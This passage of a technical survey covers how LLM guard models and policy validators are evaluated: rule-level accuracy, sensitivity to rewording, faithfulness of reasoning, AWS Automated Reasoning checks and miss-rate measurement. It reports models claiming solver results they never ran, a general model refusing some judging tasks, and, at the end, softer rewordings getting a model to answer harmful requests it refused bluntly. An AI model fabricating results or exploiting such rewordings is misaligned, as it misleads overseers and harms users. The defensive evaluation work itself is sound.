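This calculation is an illustration and does not come from *SafePyramid*, but the same arithmetic can be applied to the benchmark's results. If errors were independent, GPT-5.5's score of 54.0% on single rules, where policies average 16 rules, would imply an accuracy of about 96% per rule. Its 35.3% on policies with exceptions and conditions, which average 29 rules, would imply the same accuracy, so the extra length could account for the whole drop. Length alone cannot explain the collapse of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whose implied accuracy per rule falls from 94% to 87%, so the exceptions and conditions must have caused much of it.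 These estimates are rough because one misread sentence can spoil several verdicts.

Naming every violated rule is harder than deciding whether to block. If an answer violates six rules and the model finds only one, a validator that blocks on any violation still makes the right decision. Exact-match scores therefore understate how well these models would do at simply blocking bad answers. The full list matters when different rules lead to different actions, or when the software sends the list back to the model that wrote the answer for another draft.

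A false alarm on any one rule is enough to block an acceptable answer. With 20 rules and a 3% chance of a false alarm on each, the validator would block 46% of acceptable answers. To keep that share below 1%, the chance per rule would have to be about 0.05%. False alarms should be rarer in ordinary traffic, where most rules are irrelevant to most answers, than in *SafePyramid*, where the distractors are designed to resemble the conversation. Even so, each added rule increases the chance that the validator will block an acceptable answer.

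### Judging each rule separately

The developer can instead ask the model about one rule at a time and have ordinary code assemble the list. This raised gpt-oss-safeguard-120b's average rule matching rate across the three kinds of policy from 23.6% to 52.4%, nearly level with GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 improved only slightly, from 54.2% to 55.5%. Its exact matches rose sharply on policies with exceptions and conditions but fell on single rules, where separate questions should be easiest.

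Part of the improvement comes from the fact that, in this version of the test, the benchmark supplied each rule with the relevant parts of the policy already organised. An operator would have to do that sorting and pay for one call per rule. The results justify trying this approach with a small guard model, but they suggest keeping the single call for a strong model with a flat list of rules.

Another option is to give a strong model more time to work. GPT-5.5's rule matching rate was 5.5 percentage points higher at its highest reasoning setting than at its low setting on policies with exceptions and conditions, and 14.5 points higher on unfamiliar frameworks, but changed little on single rules. Zhang and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.7 on a sample of 900 cases inside Claude Code, software that lets a model work through a task in steps. Its exact matches on policies with exceptions and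 conditions rose from 33.3% to 41.1%. As a compromise, *AdaGuard* (2026) proposes that guard models give a separate verdict on each policy supplied but write out their reasoning only for those they predict will be difficult.

A general-purpose model may also refuse to judge a case. GPT-5.5 refused 7.9% of the *SafePyramid* cases when it received the whole policy, and the scores exclude those cases. A validator in a working application can't leave cases out, so its developer has to decide in advance whether a refusal counts as a pass or a block.

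### Repeated runs and reworded policies

The same model can give different verdicts on the same input. To reduce this variation, developers usually set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each word, to zero. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested this on two older, small judges. The rate at which repeated verdicts changed fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining variation probably comes from the provider's computers, which can round numbers differently depending on how they group requests.

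When a model judges the same input repeatedly, its verdict changes mostly in close cases. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the same 50 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature zero. It gave the same verdict all ten times for 80% of the pairs. For the others, about a third of the repeated verdicts conflicted. Picking the better of two answers differs from checking a policy, but verdicts on borderline answers probably vary in both.

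Suppose a validator should block a borderline answer but does so only 70% of the time. If the user asks three times and the application generates the same answer each time, the answer has a 66% chance of getting through at least once. Taking a majority vote of three verdicts on each answer raises the chance of blocking it from 70% to 78%, but triples the number of calls. Voting doesn't correct mistakes that the validator makes every time.

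Rewording a policy can change verdicts too, even when its meaning stays the same. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) asked five models to use a written safety policy to judge records of what AI agents had done. They ran each prompt three times at temperature zero to measure how much the verdicts varied between identical runs. They then changed the policy's sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms, or moved the exceptions to the front. They tested only rewrites that three people agreed had kept the meaning.

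| Model | Identical runs that disagree | Extra changes from rewording, all types | Extra changes from moving exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 points | 6.4 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 points | 6.6 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 points | 9.1 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 points | 2.7 points |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8 points | −0.8 points |

GPT-5.6-sol, the largest and newest of the five models, varied between identical runs, but rewording the policy didn't change its verdicts any more than that. The rates are probably higher than in a typical application, because Weng and colleagues deliberately included many cases on which human labellers had disagreed. Rewording still had an effect on the four smaller models when only clear cases were counted. Adding irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number, also changed between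 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts. Developers should therefore rerun their tests after tidying up a prompt, even if the rules are the same.

The models did respond to real changes in the policy. When Weng and colleagues replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, between 32% and 71% of verdicts changed, almost all of them from unsafe to safe. This supports OpenAI's argument that operators can adjust a validator by editing its policy.

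Deleting a rule tests that argument more directly, and small models often fail the test. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took unsafe examples and removed only the rule that each one violated, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, switched to "safe" in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned first. DynaGuard-8B, a guard model trained to apply supplied policies, switched in only 36%. It seems to have applied its own standard of harm to many of the examples, much as Alloula and colleagues found with safety judges. Shuffling the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy, from 81.7% to 74.2%. If an operator relaxes a policy, the validator may continue to block what the old version prohibited.

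### Whether the reasons match the verdict

OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's chain of thought can contain invented material, including language that does not reflect the policy given to the model. Anyone reviewing the reasoning therefore has to check it against the policy.

The reasoning can also contradict the verdict. In *ConsisGuard*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe guard models that identify a risk in their reasoning but then label the text safe, and others that give reasons to allow a text but then label it unsafe. They found both errors in a model trained on ordinary examples of reasoning, and found fewer of both when they kept only training examples in which the reasoning applied the policy correctly and led to the verdict.

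A guard model's reasoning may have little effect on its verdict, even when the two agree. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) had a guard model write new chains of thought for the same inputs and found that the verdict almost never changed. The verdict may have been determined before the model wrote any reasons, or easy cases may have several good arguments for the same conclusion. Adding reasoning did not improve accuracy in these experiments and sometimes reduced it, but it helped GPT-5.5 a lot on *SafePyramid*'s hardest policies. Reasoning seems to be worth the extra computation mainly when rules interact or use unfamiliar terms.

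Irrelevant information can also influence the explanation. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had models compare pairs of summaries with labels showing what kind of system had written each one. Some of the labels were false, and the models' explanations shifted to fit the labels even though the summaries had not changed. The effect shrank when the models first had to write notes citing passages from the source, then score the summaries using only those notes, which they could not edit. A policy check could similarly require the model to quote the offending sentence and the relevant rule before giving a verdict. Tapwal and colleagues tested the method only on summaries, so we don't yet know whether it would help with policy checks.

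A stated reason can also be true but incomplete. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar, 2026) examines how 20 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, explained refusals that exact rules had already decided. In one case, a family applying for public housing had too many assets and also owned a suitable home, either of which was enough to disqualify it. Gemma-4-12B mentioned only the assets, so a family that followed the explanation would reduce its assets, reapply and be refused again. When an application had several grounds for refusal, 37% of the explanations that fully described at least one of them would have led to another refusal in this way. The five models from Anthropic and OpenAI did much better, citing enough grounds in 92% to 99% of such cases.

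If a validator sends a failed answer back for another draft but names only one of three violated rules, the next draft can fix that one and still fail on the other two. Asking for every rule behind the refusal improved the explanations from all the open models that had room to improve, so the prompt should request the full list even when one violation is enough to block the answer.

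## Translating the policy into code or formal logic

Ordinary code applies a rule the same way every time, whereas a language model can interpret the same policy differently from one run to the next. It therefore makes sense to use code for any part of a policy it can decide, such as whether an answer is valid JSON, a leave type is on the company's list, the lines of a bill add up to the total, or a cited page exists. These checks take almost no compute, and developers can test them like any other software.

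An answer can pass validation checks and still be wrong. Suppose an HR assistant fills in a leave form with the type "parental", a start date of 1 March 2027, an end date of 23 May 2027, a length of 12 weeks and a link to the staff handbook. The type is on the list of allowed values, the dates span exactly 12 weeks and the link opens. But the handbook requires more than 12 months' service, and the employee joined eight months ago.

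Model outputs often have the correct format but wrong values. For *ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (2026), a dataset for training models to fill in fixed structures, annotators reviewed 100 model outputs whose format was correct by construction. They changed 272 of the 858 values, or 32%. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) found that nearly all models can produce valid JSON, but the best accuracy on the values was 83.0% for text sources, 67.2% for images and 23.7% for audio.

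Code can catch a wrong value only if it can look up or calculate the right one. To catch the mistake on the leave form, it would need the employee's length of service and the handbook's eligibility rule, written so that a program can apply it.

### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

AWS sells a service that turns written rules into formal logic. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) announced its general availability in August 2025. The developer uploads a document such as a staff handbook, and language models extract variables and rules from it. The developer reviews these using a report that links each one to its source sentences, then writes test questions with expected results and corrects whatever fails.

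Once the policy is in use, language models translate each question and answer into values for the variables. A solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then compares those values with the rules.

AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* illustrates this with a parental leave policy that has three variables: whether the employee is full-time, how many months they have worked, and whether they are eligible. The first rule is

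`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

The arrow means "if … then", so the rule makes full-time employees with more than 12 months' service eligible. Now suppose an employee writes, "I'm full-time and I've been here for 18 months. Can I take parental leave?" and the assistant answers yes. The translation has two parts:

- premises *P*: `isFullTime = true`, `tenureMonths = 18`
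- claim *C*: `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`

Let *M* stand for all the policy's rules. The solver first checks whether *M* and *P* can be true together. If they can't, the result is IMPOSSIBLE. This check has to come first because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. The solver then tries the claim and its opposite:

- If *M*, *P* and not-*C* can't all be true, the claim must be true and the result is VALID.
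- If *M*, *P* and *C* can't all be true, the claim must be false and the result is INVALID.
- If both combinations are possible, the result is SATISFIABLE, meaning that the claim might be true but does not follow.

The first rule implies that the employee with 18 months' service is eligible. Assuming the opposite produces a contradiction, so the answer is VALID.

If the employee has worked for only eight months, a "yes" should be INVALID, but with this one rule it isn't. The rule states what happens above 12 months and leaves everything else open. The policy needs a second rule, which AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy* supplies:

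`(=> (and isFullTime (<= tenureMonths 12)) (not eligibleForParentalLeave))`

| Facts in the question | Answer | First rule only | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | Yes | VALID | VALID |
| Full-time, 8 months | Yes | SATISFIABLE | INVALID |
| Full-time, 8 months | No | SATISFIABLE | VALID |
| 18 months, hours not mentioned | Yes | SATISFIABLE | SATISFIABLE |
| Part-time, 18 months | Yes | SATISFIABLE | SATISFIABLE |

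In the fourth row, the missing fact is the employee's hours. The service returns one scenario in which the claim is true and one in which it is false, and the application can use them to rewrite the answer as "Yes, if you work full-time", which is VALID. The last row shows a gap in the policy. The solver doesn't infer from "full-time staff qualify" that part-time staff don't, though most people would. If the company means to exclude part-time staff, it has to add a third rule.

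Ambiguous results come from differences between translations. Suppose a full-time employee writes "I've been here for 2 years", and the description of `tenureMonths` is "How long the employee has worked". Two of the three translating models might convert this to 24 months while the third enters 2. The answer "yes" is VALID on the first reading and INVALID on the second. By default all three translations have to agree, so the service returns TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS with both readings. A description that tells the models to convert years to months would probably fix this.

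### What the solver adds

A solver is most useful when several conditions interact. The AWS team that built the service (An, Bayless and colleagues) gives the example of a park that charges $50, or $37.50 in the low season. A senior with $35.40 asks a chatbot whether she can get in. The usual 40% senior discount lowers the low-season price to $22.50, but a $10 processing fee and then 10% tax raise it to $35.75. The chatbot correctly answers that she can't afford it.

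The policy also lets visitors pay part of the fee in credits, which cost 60 cents each and are worth a dollar. Using them caps her discount at 25%, so the fee before tax rises to $38.125. But she can buy 15 credits for $9 and pay the other $23.125 in cash. With tax, the total is $35.34, within her budget. The solver found this combination and returned SATISFIABLE. Two Claude models from 2025 accepted the chatbot's answer as correct.

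### Two translations that can go wrong

The solver's result is a proof about the variables and rules it receives. It applies to the real policy and the real answer only if the language models translated both correctly.

An error in the first translation affects every later check. AWS describes a rule that was mistranslated as requiring 24 months' service when the document required 12. The check would then label a correct "yes" to someone with 18 months' service INVALID, even though its proof was logically sound.

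Exceptions are a common source of such errors. People understand that a specific exception overrides a general statement, but in this kind of logic all rules apply at once. AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices* therefore tells developers to write each exception into the rule it limits. In Ryanair's refund policy, one sentence rules out refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated, and a later passage allows them for passengers who were denied boarding. The service extracted both as unconditional rules. When a passenger who had been denied boarding asked about a refund, the two rules contradicted each other and the service returned IMPOSSIBLE.

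The second translation can be wrong even when all the models agree, because checking for agreement catches only mistakes that differ between models. If all three translate "2 years" as 2 months, the service gives the translation its highest confidence score and marks a correct "yes" as INVALID.

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose a way to test the translation from rule to logic without reference answers. A model translates a rule into logic, then back into English, then into logic again. If a solver finds the two logical versions equivalent, that is evidence that the translation kept the meaning, though a misreading that survives both directions would still pass. They tried the test on Texas transport and wildlife law.

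### Statements the policy has no words for

Parts of an answer may have no translation. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has a variable for having a doctor's note but none for whether it is fake, the result may be VALID. The service will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, but an application that reads only the result will miss that warning.

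Adding variables helps only with facts that someone has thought of. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) tested the translation of driving law into logic and found that missing vocabulary was the main limit. The same method had nonetheless reached 96.4% and 100% accuracy on two strictly filtered benchmarks.

The service also supports only US English. If any part of a submission is encoded, for instance in Base64, which rewrites text as a string of letters and digits, the service might not evaluate any of the submission. It doesn't detect off-topic answers or protect against instructions hidden in the text. It only detects problems, so the application must block, rewrite or release the answer. An application that blocks only INVALID answers would release everything the service could not translate, so the developer has to choose an action for every possible result and for cases where the service returns none.

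### How many correct answers it confirms

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) reports that its method exceeds 99% soundness. A later version, by An, Bayless and colleagues, gives the counts behind that figure.

The team started from 391 questions and answers about 59 policy documents. Many answers were correct only under stated conditions, so the team could create faulty versions mechanically. Removing a condition made an answer incomplete, reversing a condition made it wrong, and merging contradictory answers produced an impossible one. The final set had 377 valid examples and 186 that were not valid. The service extracted the rules from each document without human correction. The team ran every example three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions.

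The service confirmed 169 of the 1,131 correct answers and 10 of the 558 others. The paper defines soundness as

1 − (wrong confirmations / all decisions) = 1 − 10/1,689 = 99.4%.

A checker that never confirmed anything would score 100% on this measure, so the team also reports recall, defined here as the share of correct answers confirmed. Recall was 14.9%, which left 962 correct answers unconfirmed. An application that blocked everything without a VALID result would have a miss rate of 1.8% and a false-block rate of 85%.

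AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation* (2025) advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses", which a buyer could easily take to mean that the service confirms nearly all correct answers. But AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock* limits the figure to unambiguous translations.

The same test included other methods:

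| Method | Correct answers confirmed | Other answers confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| AWS service, all three translations agree | 14.9% | 1.8% |
| AWS service, two of three agree | 16.9% | 2.5% |
| AWS service, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% |
| LLM judge, all three calls agree | 32.4% | 5.4% |
| LLM judge, one call with extended reasoning | 55.0% | 8.8% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which looks for inconsistency between responses | 86.3% | 21.1% |

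With one translation, the service made about the same trade-off as three calls to a prompted judge. Requiring three translations to agree brought wrong confirmations below 2% but also eliminated almost half of the correct ones. The logic alone does not seem to have given the service a clear advantage here. The comparison used mechanically edited answers, which may differ from the mistakes models make, so it may not carry over to real traffic.

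Correcting the extracted rules helped a lot in a case study on Ryanair's policy. After people spent several hours revising them, recall rose from 25% to 45.5% and wrong confirmations fell from two to none. However, the test had only 62 examples, and about two-thirds of them were not held out from the revision.

An application can also send an unconfirmed answer back to the model with the solver's findings. On policies from six businesses, three rounds of revision raised the share of VALID answers from 9% to 46%. The gain was smaller on the main test set, from 10.5% to 23.6% after ten rounds. The service judged the revised answers, so these figures include any mistakes it made. Revision worked well when an answer contradicted the rules or left out a condition. It never fixed an IMPOSSIBLE result and rarely fixed an ambiguous translation, since both problems usually come from the policy's rules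 or variables.

### The June 2026 refinement tools

In June 2026, AWS partly automated policy repair. *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) describes two tools. One proposes changes that would make a failing policy pass its tests. The other rewrites variable descriptions and types to reduce ambiguous translations. In the leave example, it might add an instruction to convert years to months. The developer approves each proposed change to the rules before it takes effect.

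The first tool depends on the quality of the tests. If no test covers part-time staff, the policy can pass every test without a rule for part-time staff. If a test has the wrong expected result, the tool may propose a change that makes a correct rule wrong. A reviewer should therefore compare each change with the source document and hold back some tests to check the repaired policy on questions the tool did not use.

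### How much of a policy becomes rules

AWS's examples start from policies that already read like rules. *Executable Governance for AI* (Datla, Vurity and colleagues, 2025) describes Policy-to-Tests, software that extracts rules from a broader range of documents, such as the EU's AI Act, the US health privacy rule HIPAA, and Microsoft's standard for responsible AI. It stores each rule in a record with fixed fields for whom the rule covers, its conditions, its exceptions and the evidence that would show compliance.

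Five documents produced 427 distinct rules. The software classed 58.8% of them as testable in some way, but only 50 as testable by examining a system's inputs and outputs. Of those 50, 31 came from HIPAA and none from the selected articles of the AI Act. Many governance rules are about what an organisation does, such as keeping records of why it needed sensitive data, and checking a system's answers cannot establish whether the organisation did so.

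On the four documents with published scores, the extraction produced a rule for only 55% to 76% of the passages where human annotators had found one. It sometimes dropped or softened qualifiers, and it had trouble with nested exceptions and with conditions that appeared elsewhere in the document. It could also blur the difference between "may", "should" and "shall", which can turn a permission into a duty.

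Even a few rules can help if they are about the answer itself. Datla and colleagues added three HIPAA rules to an assistant as output checks and tested it with 60 prompts, two-thirds of which disguised or combined requests to get around the rules. The violation rate, as judged by an LLM, fell from 34% to 5%. The test covered only those three rules, so it doesn't show that the assistant complied with HIPAA.

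### Letting the model find facts and the logic decide

Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, tested a similar division of labour on confidentiality agreements. Their system breaks each company guideline into yes-or-no questions that a language model can answer from the contract, and a formula combines the answers. One guideline objects to contracts that treat information as confidential without requiring anyone to label it. The contract violates it if

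It covers written information without requiring marking, covers spoken information without requiring written confirmation, or waives marking altogether.

The model answers five questions about what the contract contains. It never has to decide whether the contract complies.

The team applied 95 guidelines to five real contracts, giving 475 decisions that the company's legal staff had verified. With GPT-4.1, PolicyGuard was right 93.4% of the time, compared with about 75% when the same model received the guideline and the contract in a prompt. Labeling every decision compliant would have scored 86.5%, so accuracy is a poor measure here. PolicyGuard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on the violations, was 73.7, compared with about 42 for prompting. The prompted model found many of the violations, but at least half of the violations it reported were false. PolicyGuard's precision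 still varied widely, from 47.9% on one contract to 83.8% on another.

PolicyGuard was also more consistent. It made the right decision in all ten repeated runs for 92.1% of the cases, compared with 69.1% for direct prompting.

Part of this improvement came from clearer wording rather than logic. Before writing a formula, PolicyGuard rewrites each guideline as an explicit condition. Adding that condition to the ordinary prompt raised accuracy from 76.1% to 84.4%, nearly half of the total gain. A stronger model also narrows PolicyGuard's lead. On 40 of the guidelines, Claude Opus 4.6 working from the original text had an F1 of 65.4, while PolicyGuard with the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 70.8. A developer who doesn't want to maintain formulas can get some of the benefit by writing clearer rules.

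The formulas make mistakes easier to locate. One of PolicyGuard's questions was whether the contract required marking "at the time of disclosure", a condition the guideline didn't contain. Reviewers corrected that question and left the formula alone. In another case, the model answered every question correctly but the formula was too broad, so they changed only the formula. With a single prompt, it would have been much harder to tell whether the mistake was in the questions or in the logic combining the answers.

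### Arithmetic and judgement

*Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules* (Nair, Lipka and Daly, 2026) compared policies that involve calculation with one that relies on judgement. Claude Opus 4.7 translated each policy into a logic program once. Then, for each query, a smaller model extracted the facts and a solver worked out the result. Unlike AWS's rules, these programs can include defaults, such as treating part-time staff as ineligible unless a rule makes them eligible.

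The table gives the range of accuracy across four models, from the 8-billion-parameter Granite-4.1 to GPT-OSS-120B.

| Task | Policy in the prompt | Facts extracted, then solver |
|---|---|---|
| Airline tickets and baggage fees | 1–38% | 61–100% |
| Income tax | 0–10% | 31% |
| Salary rules in basketball trades | 12–39% | 36–50% |
| Workplace conduct | 95–96% | 93–97% |

These systems calculate an answer themselves. A validator could do the same and compare the result with the figure in the assistant's draft. The measured gap between the methods is probably wider than it would be in practice, because the prompted models' replies averaged only 63 tokens (word pieces) on the airline task and 28 on tax, which left little room to work through the calculation.

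All four models scored 31% on tax, and their scores also matched at each level of difficulty. The likely cause is the logic program they shared, and Nair and colleagues acknowledge that some of their programs have gaps. A better model for extracting facts would not have helped.

Other failures came from extraction errors. Granite-4.1 recorded a flight from Wuhan to Portland as a domestic US route, so the solver applied the wrong fees. In a tax case, it copied $29,314 as $29,114, and the $200 error changed the final result by $1,956.

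The workplace conduct rules were simple, such as a ban on working under the influence of drugs or alcohol, so they required almost no logical reasoning from the solver. The difficult part was interpreting the messages. One message reminded staff that using vape pens before meetings violates company policy. Granite-4.1 picked up the mention of vaping, and the system classified the reminder as unsafe.

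### Assumptions that lawyers make and solvers don't

Much of the meaning of legal text depends on unwritten assumptions, so it fits formal logic less well than it may seem to. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 400 examples drawn from real confidentiality agreements. Each example pairs a contract clause with a statement. The original labels recorded whether the clause supports the statement as people would normally interpret it, while the new labels required strict logical proof. As a result, 71 statements that had counted as following from the contract no longer did.

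One clause allows the recipient to use information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The clause doesn't establish that the agreement states this purpose. Without that assumption, it doesn't follow that the recipient can't use the information for purposes outside the agreement, though most readers would conclude this. The two people who applied the strict standard disagreed on 19% of examples, mostly about whether a statement followed or needed an extra assumption.

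The team then asked five models to translate an expanded set of examples into logic and ran a solver on the results. Accuracy ranged from 42.1% to 74.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate this way than when it labelled the text directly, but the other four were less accurate, partly because some of their code still didn't work after three repair attempts (28.7% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B).

Some translations contained assumptions that were not in the original text. For example, a model translating a clause about returning materials on request added rules about permissions and about duties that continue after the contract ends.

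In another condition, the models were supposed to run the solver themselves and report its result. Sometimes they didn't run it and reported a result the solver would not have produced. The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS-120B to 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B. The application's own code should therefore run the solver and read the result directly, as PolicyGuard does.

### Which policies suit this method

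Formal logic works best for policies about eligibility, prices, deadlines and limits, where the conditions are numbers or named categories and the relevant facts appear in the conversation. A bank's rule that loans above a certain amount need a co-signer is a good candidate. The policy should also change rarely enough to justify the hours spent checking the translation, and its owner has to settle any ambiguity first, because a formula can have only one meaning.

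The bank's rule against recommending one financial option over another is a poor candidate for translation into logic. It would need a variable such as "the answer implies that the customer should choose this option". The language model would still have to judge whether that is true, which is the hard part, and the solver would only repeat the result. Rules about tone or political rhetoric have the same difficulty. The bank could use logic for the co-signer requirement and a prompted judge for the advice rule, even when both apply to the same answer.

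The application also needs something useful to do with answers it can't confirm. Suppose an assistant produces 1,000 answers and 990 are correct. At the recall AWS measured with uncorrected policies, the service would leave about 842 of the correct answers unconfirmed. At the rate for the corrected Ryanair policy, it would leave about 540. Leaving that many unconfirmed may be acceptable for an insurer whose staff already review every decision, since each confirmed answer saves them some work. A public chatbot with nobody to take over would have to withhold most of its correct answers or release them unconfirmed.

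## Measuring how many harmful answers get through

Users complain when a validator blocks an answer they needed, but often nobody notices when it passes a harmful one, which the log records as an ordinary pass. An operator who looks only at complaints and blocked answers will learn about false blocks and almost nothing about misses. To estimate the miss rate, someone has to find violating answers without relying on the validator, then check how many of them it passed.

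### Building the test

The test answers should come from the application itself, with its own model, prompt and documents. The developer needs the drafts from before the validator acted, because released answers have already passed. A random sample of ordinary drafts shows how often the validator blocks acceptable answers, but it will contain very few violations. To collect more, the developer can send the application requests that are likely to produce violations and keep the drafts that break the rule. It also helps to include acceptable drafts on the same subjects, since a validator that reacts to the subject alone will block them.

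People who have not seen the validator's verdicts should label each draft against the written rule. Even a few wrong labels can distort the result. Suppose 1,000 drafts include 100 violations, and the labellers get 2% of each kind wrong. They correctly mark 98 violations, but also mark 18 of the 900 acceptable drafts as violations. A perfect validator would pass those 18, so its measured miss rate would be 18 out of 116, or 16%.

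Public test sets contain labelling mistakes. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) describe a guard model for answers that they built at Astroware AI. They reviewed 3,107 apparent errors by an intermediate version and found that the test's label was wrong in 19.4% of them. Another 18.1% came from differences between the test's policy and theirs. Rechecking cases where the validator and the label disagree is worthwhile, but rechecking only those cases makes the validator look better than it is, because labels that are wrong in its favour stay in place. Developers can correct for this by also relabelling a sample of the cases where the validator and the label agree. Relabelling can't help when the right verdict depends on facts about the user that neither the labeller nor the validator can see.

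A single miss rate for all traffic can hide a much higher rate for some groups of users. A version of HaloGuard for 17 languages missed 7.5% of harmful answers on average, but 4.6% in English, 12.0% in Thai and 22.2% in Hindi. In *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a test of guard models in African languages, every family of models scored highest in English. However, nearly all the guards in a test described below did better in Chinese than in English.

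Comparisons between languages are fair only if the cases match. *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial text-safety service, found false alarms on 4.3% of harmless texts written in Ukrainian and 1.3% of those in English. All these Ukrainian false alarms came from texts written to differ as little as possible from harmful ones. The rate was 0.8% on Ukrainian translations of the English cases, so the gap is probably due more to the harder examples than to the language.

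Results also vary by topic. The service in *SITO* missed subtle cases more often than overt ones. It was weakest on topics where the text did not yet contain a harmful request, such as spreading rumours or losing control over gambling. A test set of blatant violations would have produced a lower miss rate.

Guards tend to miss more harmful content in longer texts, which matters for applications that write reports or summarise contracts. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) tested 15 guard configurations on short harmful and harmless samples placed inside harmless Wikipedia text, with inputs of between 256 and about 32,000 words. The share of harmful samples caught fell by an average of 50 percentage points from the shortest inputs to the longest. WildGuard caught 86% at 256 words but almost none at 32,000, partly because much of its output no longer followed the required format. The 20-billion-parameter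 version of gpt-oss-safeguard fell only from 84% to 69%.

When Chen and colleagues filled the long inputs with copies of the harmful sample, recall fell by only 18 points. Most of the loss therefore came from harmful text making up a small share of the input, and less from the input's length. Checking a long answer in pieces reduces this dilution, but each extra piece adds another chance of a false alarm.

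Each group in such a breakdown needs enough violations to estimate its miss rate. If a validator misses two of 20 violating answers in Hindi, the measured miss rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 32%. With 20 misses out of 200, the range narrows to roughly 6% to 15%. A developer who can't collect 200 violations for every combination of topic, language and length should at least cover the combinations where a miss would do the most harm.

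### TRACE: 18 guards on the same answers

A developer choosing a guard model can start from public comparisons. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guard models on 5,000 examples, each containing a prompt, a model's written reasoning and its final answer. The 1,993 different prompts were in English and Chinese. The harmful ones covered nine categories of risk, and the harmless ones came from real conversations with chatbots. Two ordinary safety-trained models and two copies of these models, edited to suppress refusals, answered the prompts.

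The main score is F1, calculated as

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

On final answers, F1 ranged from 34.7% for the first Llama Guard, released in 2023, to 86.1% for YuFeng-XGuard-8B, a guard model from Alibaba. A validator that blocked every answer would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 45% (the share of answers in TRACE that are unsafe) and an F1 of 62%. Four of the 18 guards scored lower than that.

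F1 depends on how common violations are, because precision does. YuFeng-XGuard-8B missed 10.6% of the unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 14.8% of the safe ones. If one answer in 1,000 were unsafe, those error rates would give it an F1 of about 1.2%. An F1 score from a test set like TRACE can help rank guards, but it doesn't predict what share of blocks will be correct in use.

Miss rates and false-block rates carry over better to real use, provided the test answers resemble real ones. The table shows how much these rates vary between guards and between tests of the same guard.

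| Guard | Test | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | Final answers in TRACE | 10.6% | 14.8% |
| PolyGuard-7B | Short texts from Chen and colleagues | 8.1% | 32.8% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | Short texts from Chen and colleagues | 58.6% | 4.3% |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Answers in WildGuardTest | 30.1% | 4.9% |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Answers in Aegis 2.0 | 7.9% | 27.0% |

On the short texts, which mix requests and answers, PolyGuard caught nearly all the harmful material but also blocked a third of the harmless material, while ShieldGemma let most of both through. On TRACE, however, Wu and colleagues found that ShieldGemma flagged far too many safe texts. Differences in the examples, the prompt or the threshold could explain the reversal. HaloGuard used the same threshold on every test but missed too much harmful material on one and blocked too much harmless material on another, which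 shows that the examples alone can cause such a reversal. A developer who read only one of these reports could easily pick a guard that misses or blocks too much.

TRACE has two further limits as a forecast. First, most of its labels came from a vote among three large models, each of which quoted the passage that supported its verdict. People relabelled a text only when no model on the winning side had quoted a passage that appeared in it. If two models made the same mistake and at least one quoted a real passage, the wrong label would stand. Second, the unsafe answers may be unusually blatant, because half of the models that wrote them could no longer refuse properly. A well-behaved assistant makes fewer mistakes, and they are probably subtler.

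### What the model would have refused anyway

A monitor that reads requests adds nothing when it catches one the model would have refused. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) measured how much these catches inflate test results. Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and had a model write each in three wordings, from indirect to blunt, with the same aim. Karne then sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, the protected model, and counted a version as answered if the model complied at least once.

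Gemma answered 12 of the requests in their bluntest wording and 340 in their most indirect. To test whether the indirect versions were simply milder requests that it would be right to answer, Karne had two automatic graders judge the answers against the original request. Gemma refused 344 requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer wording, and for 297 of these, both graders found at least one harmful answer. Two people checked a sample of 200 answers and judged nearly all of them harmful.

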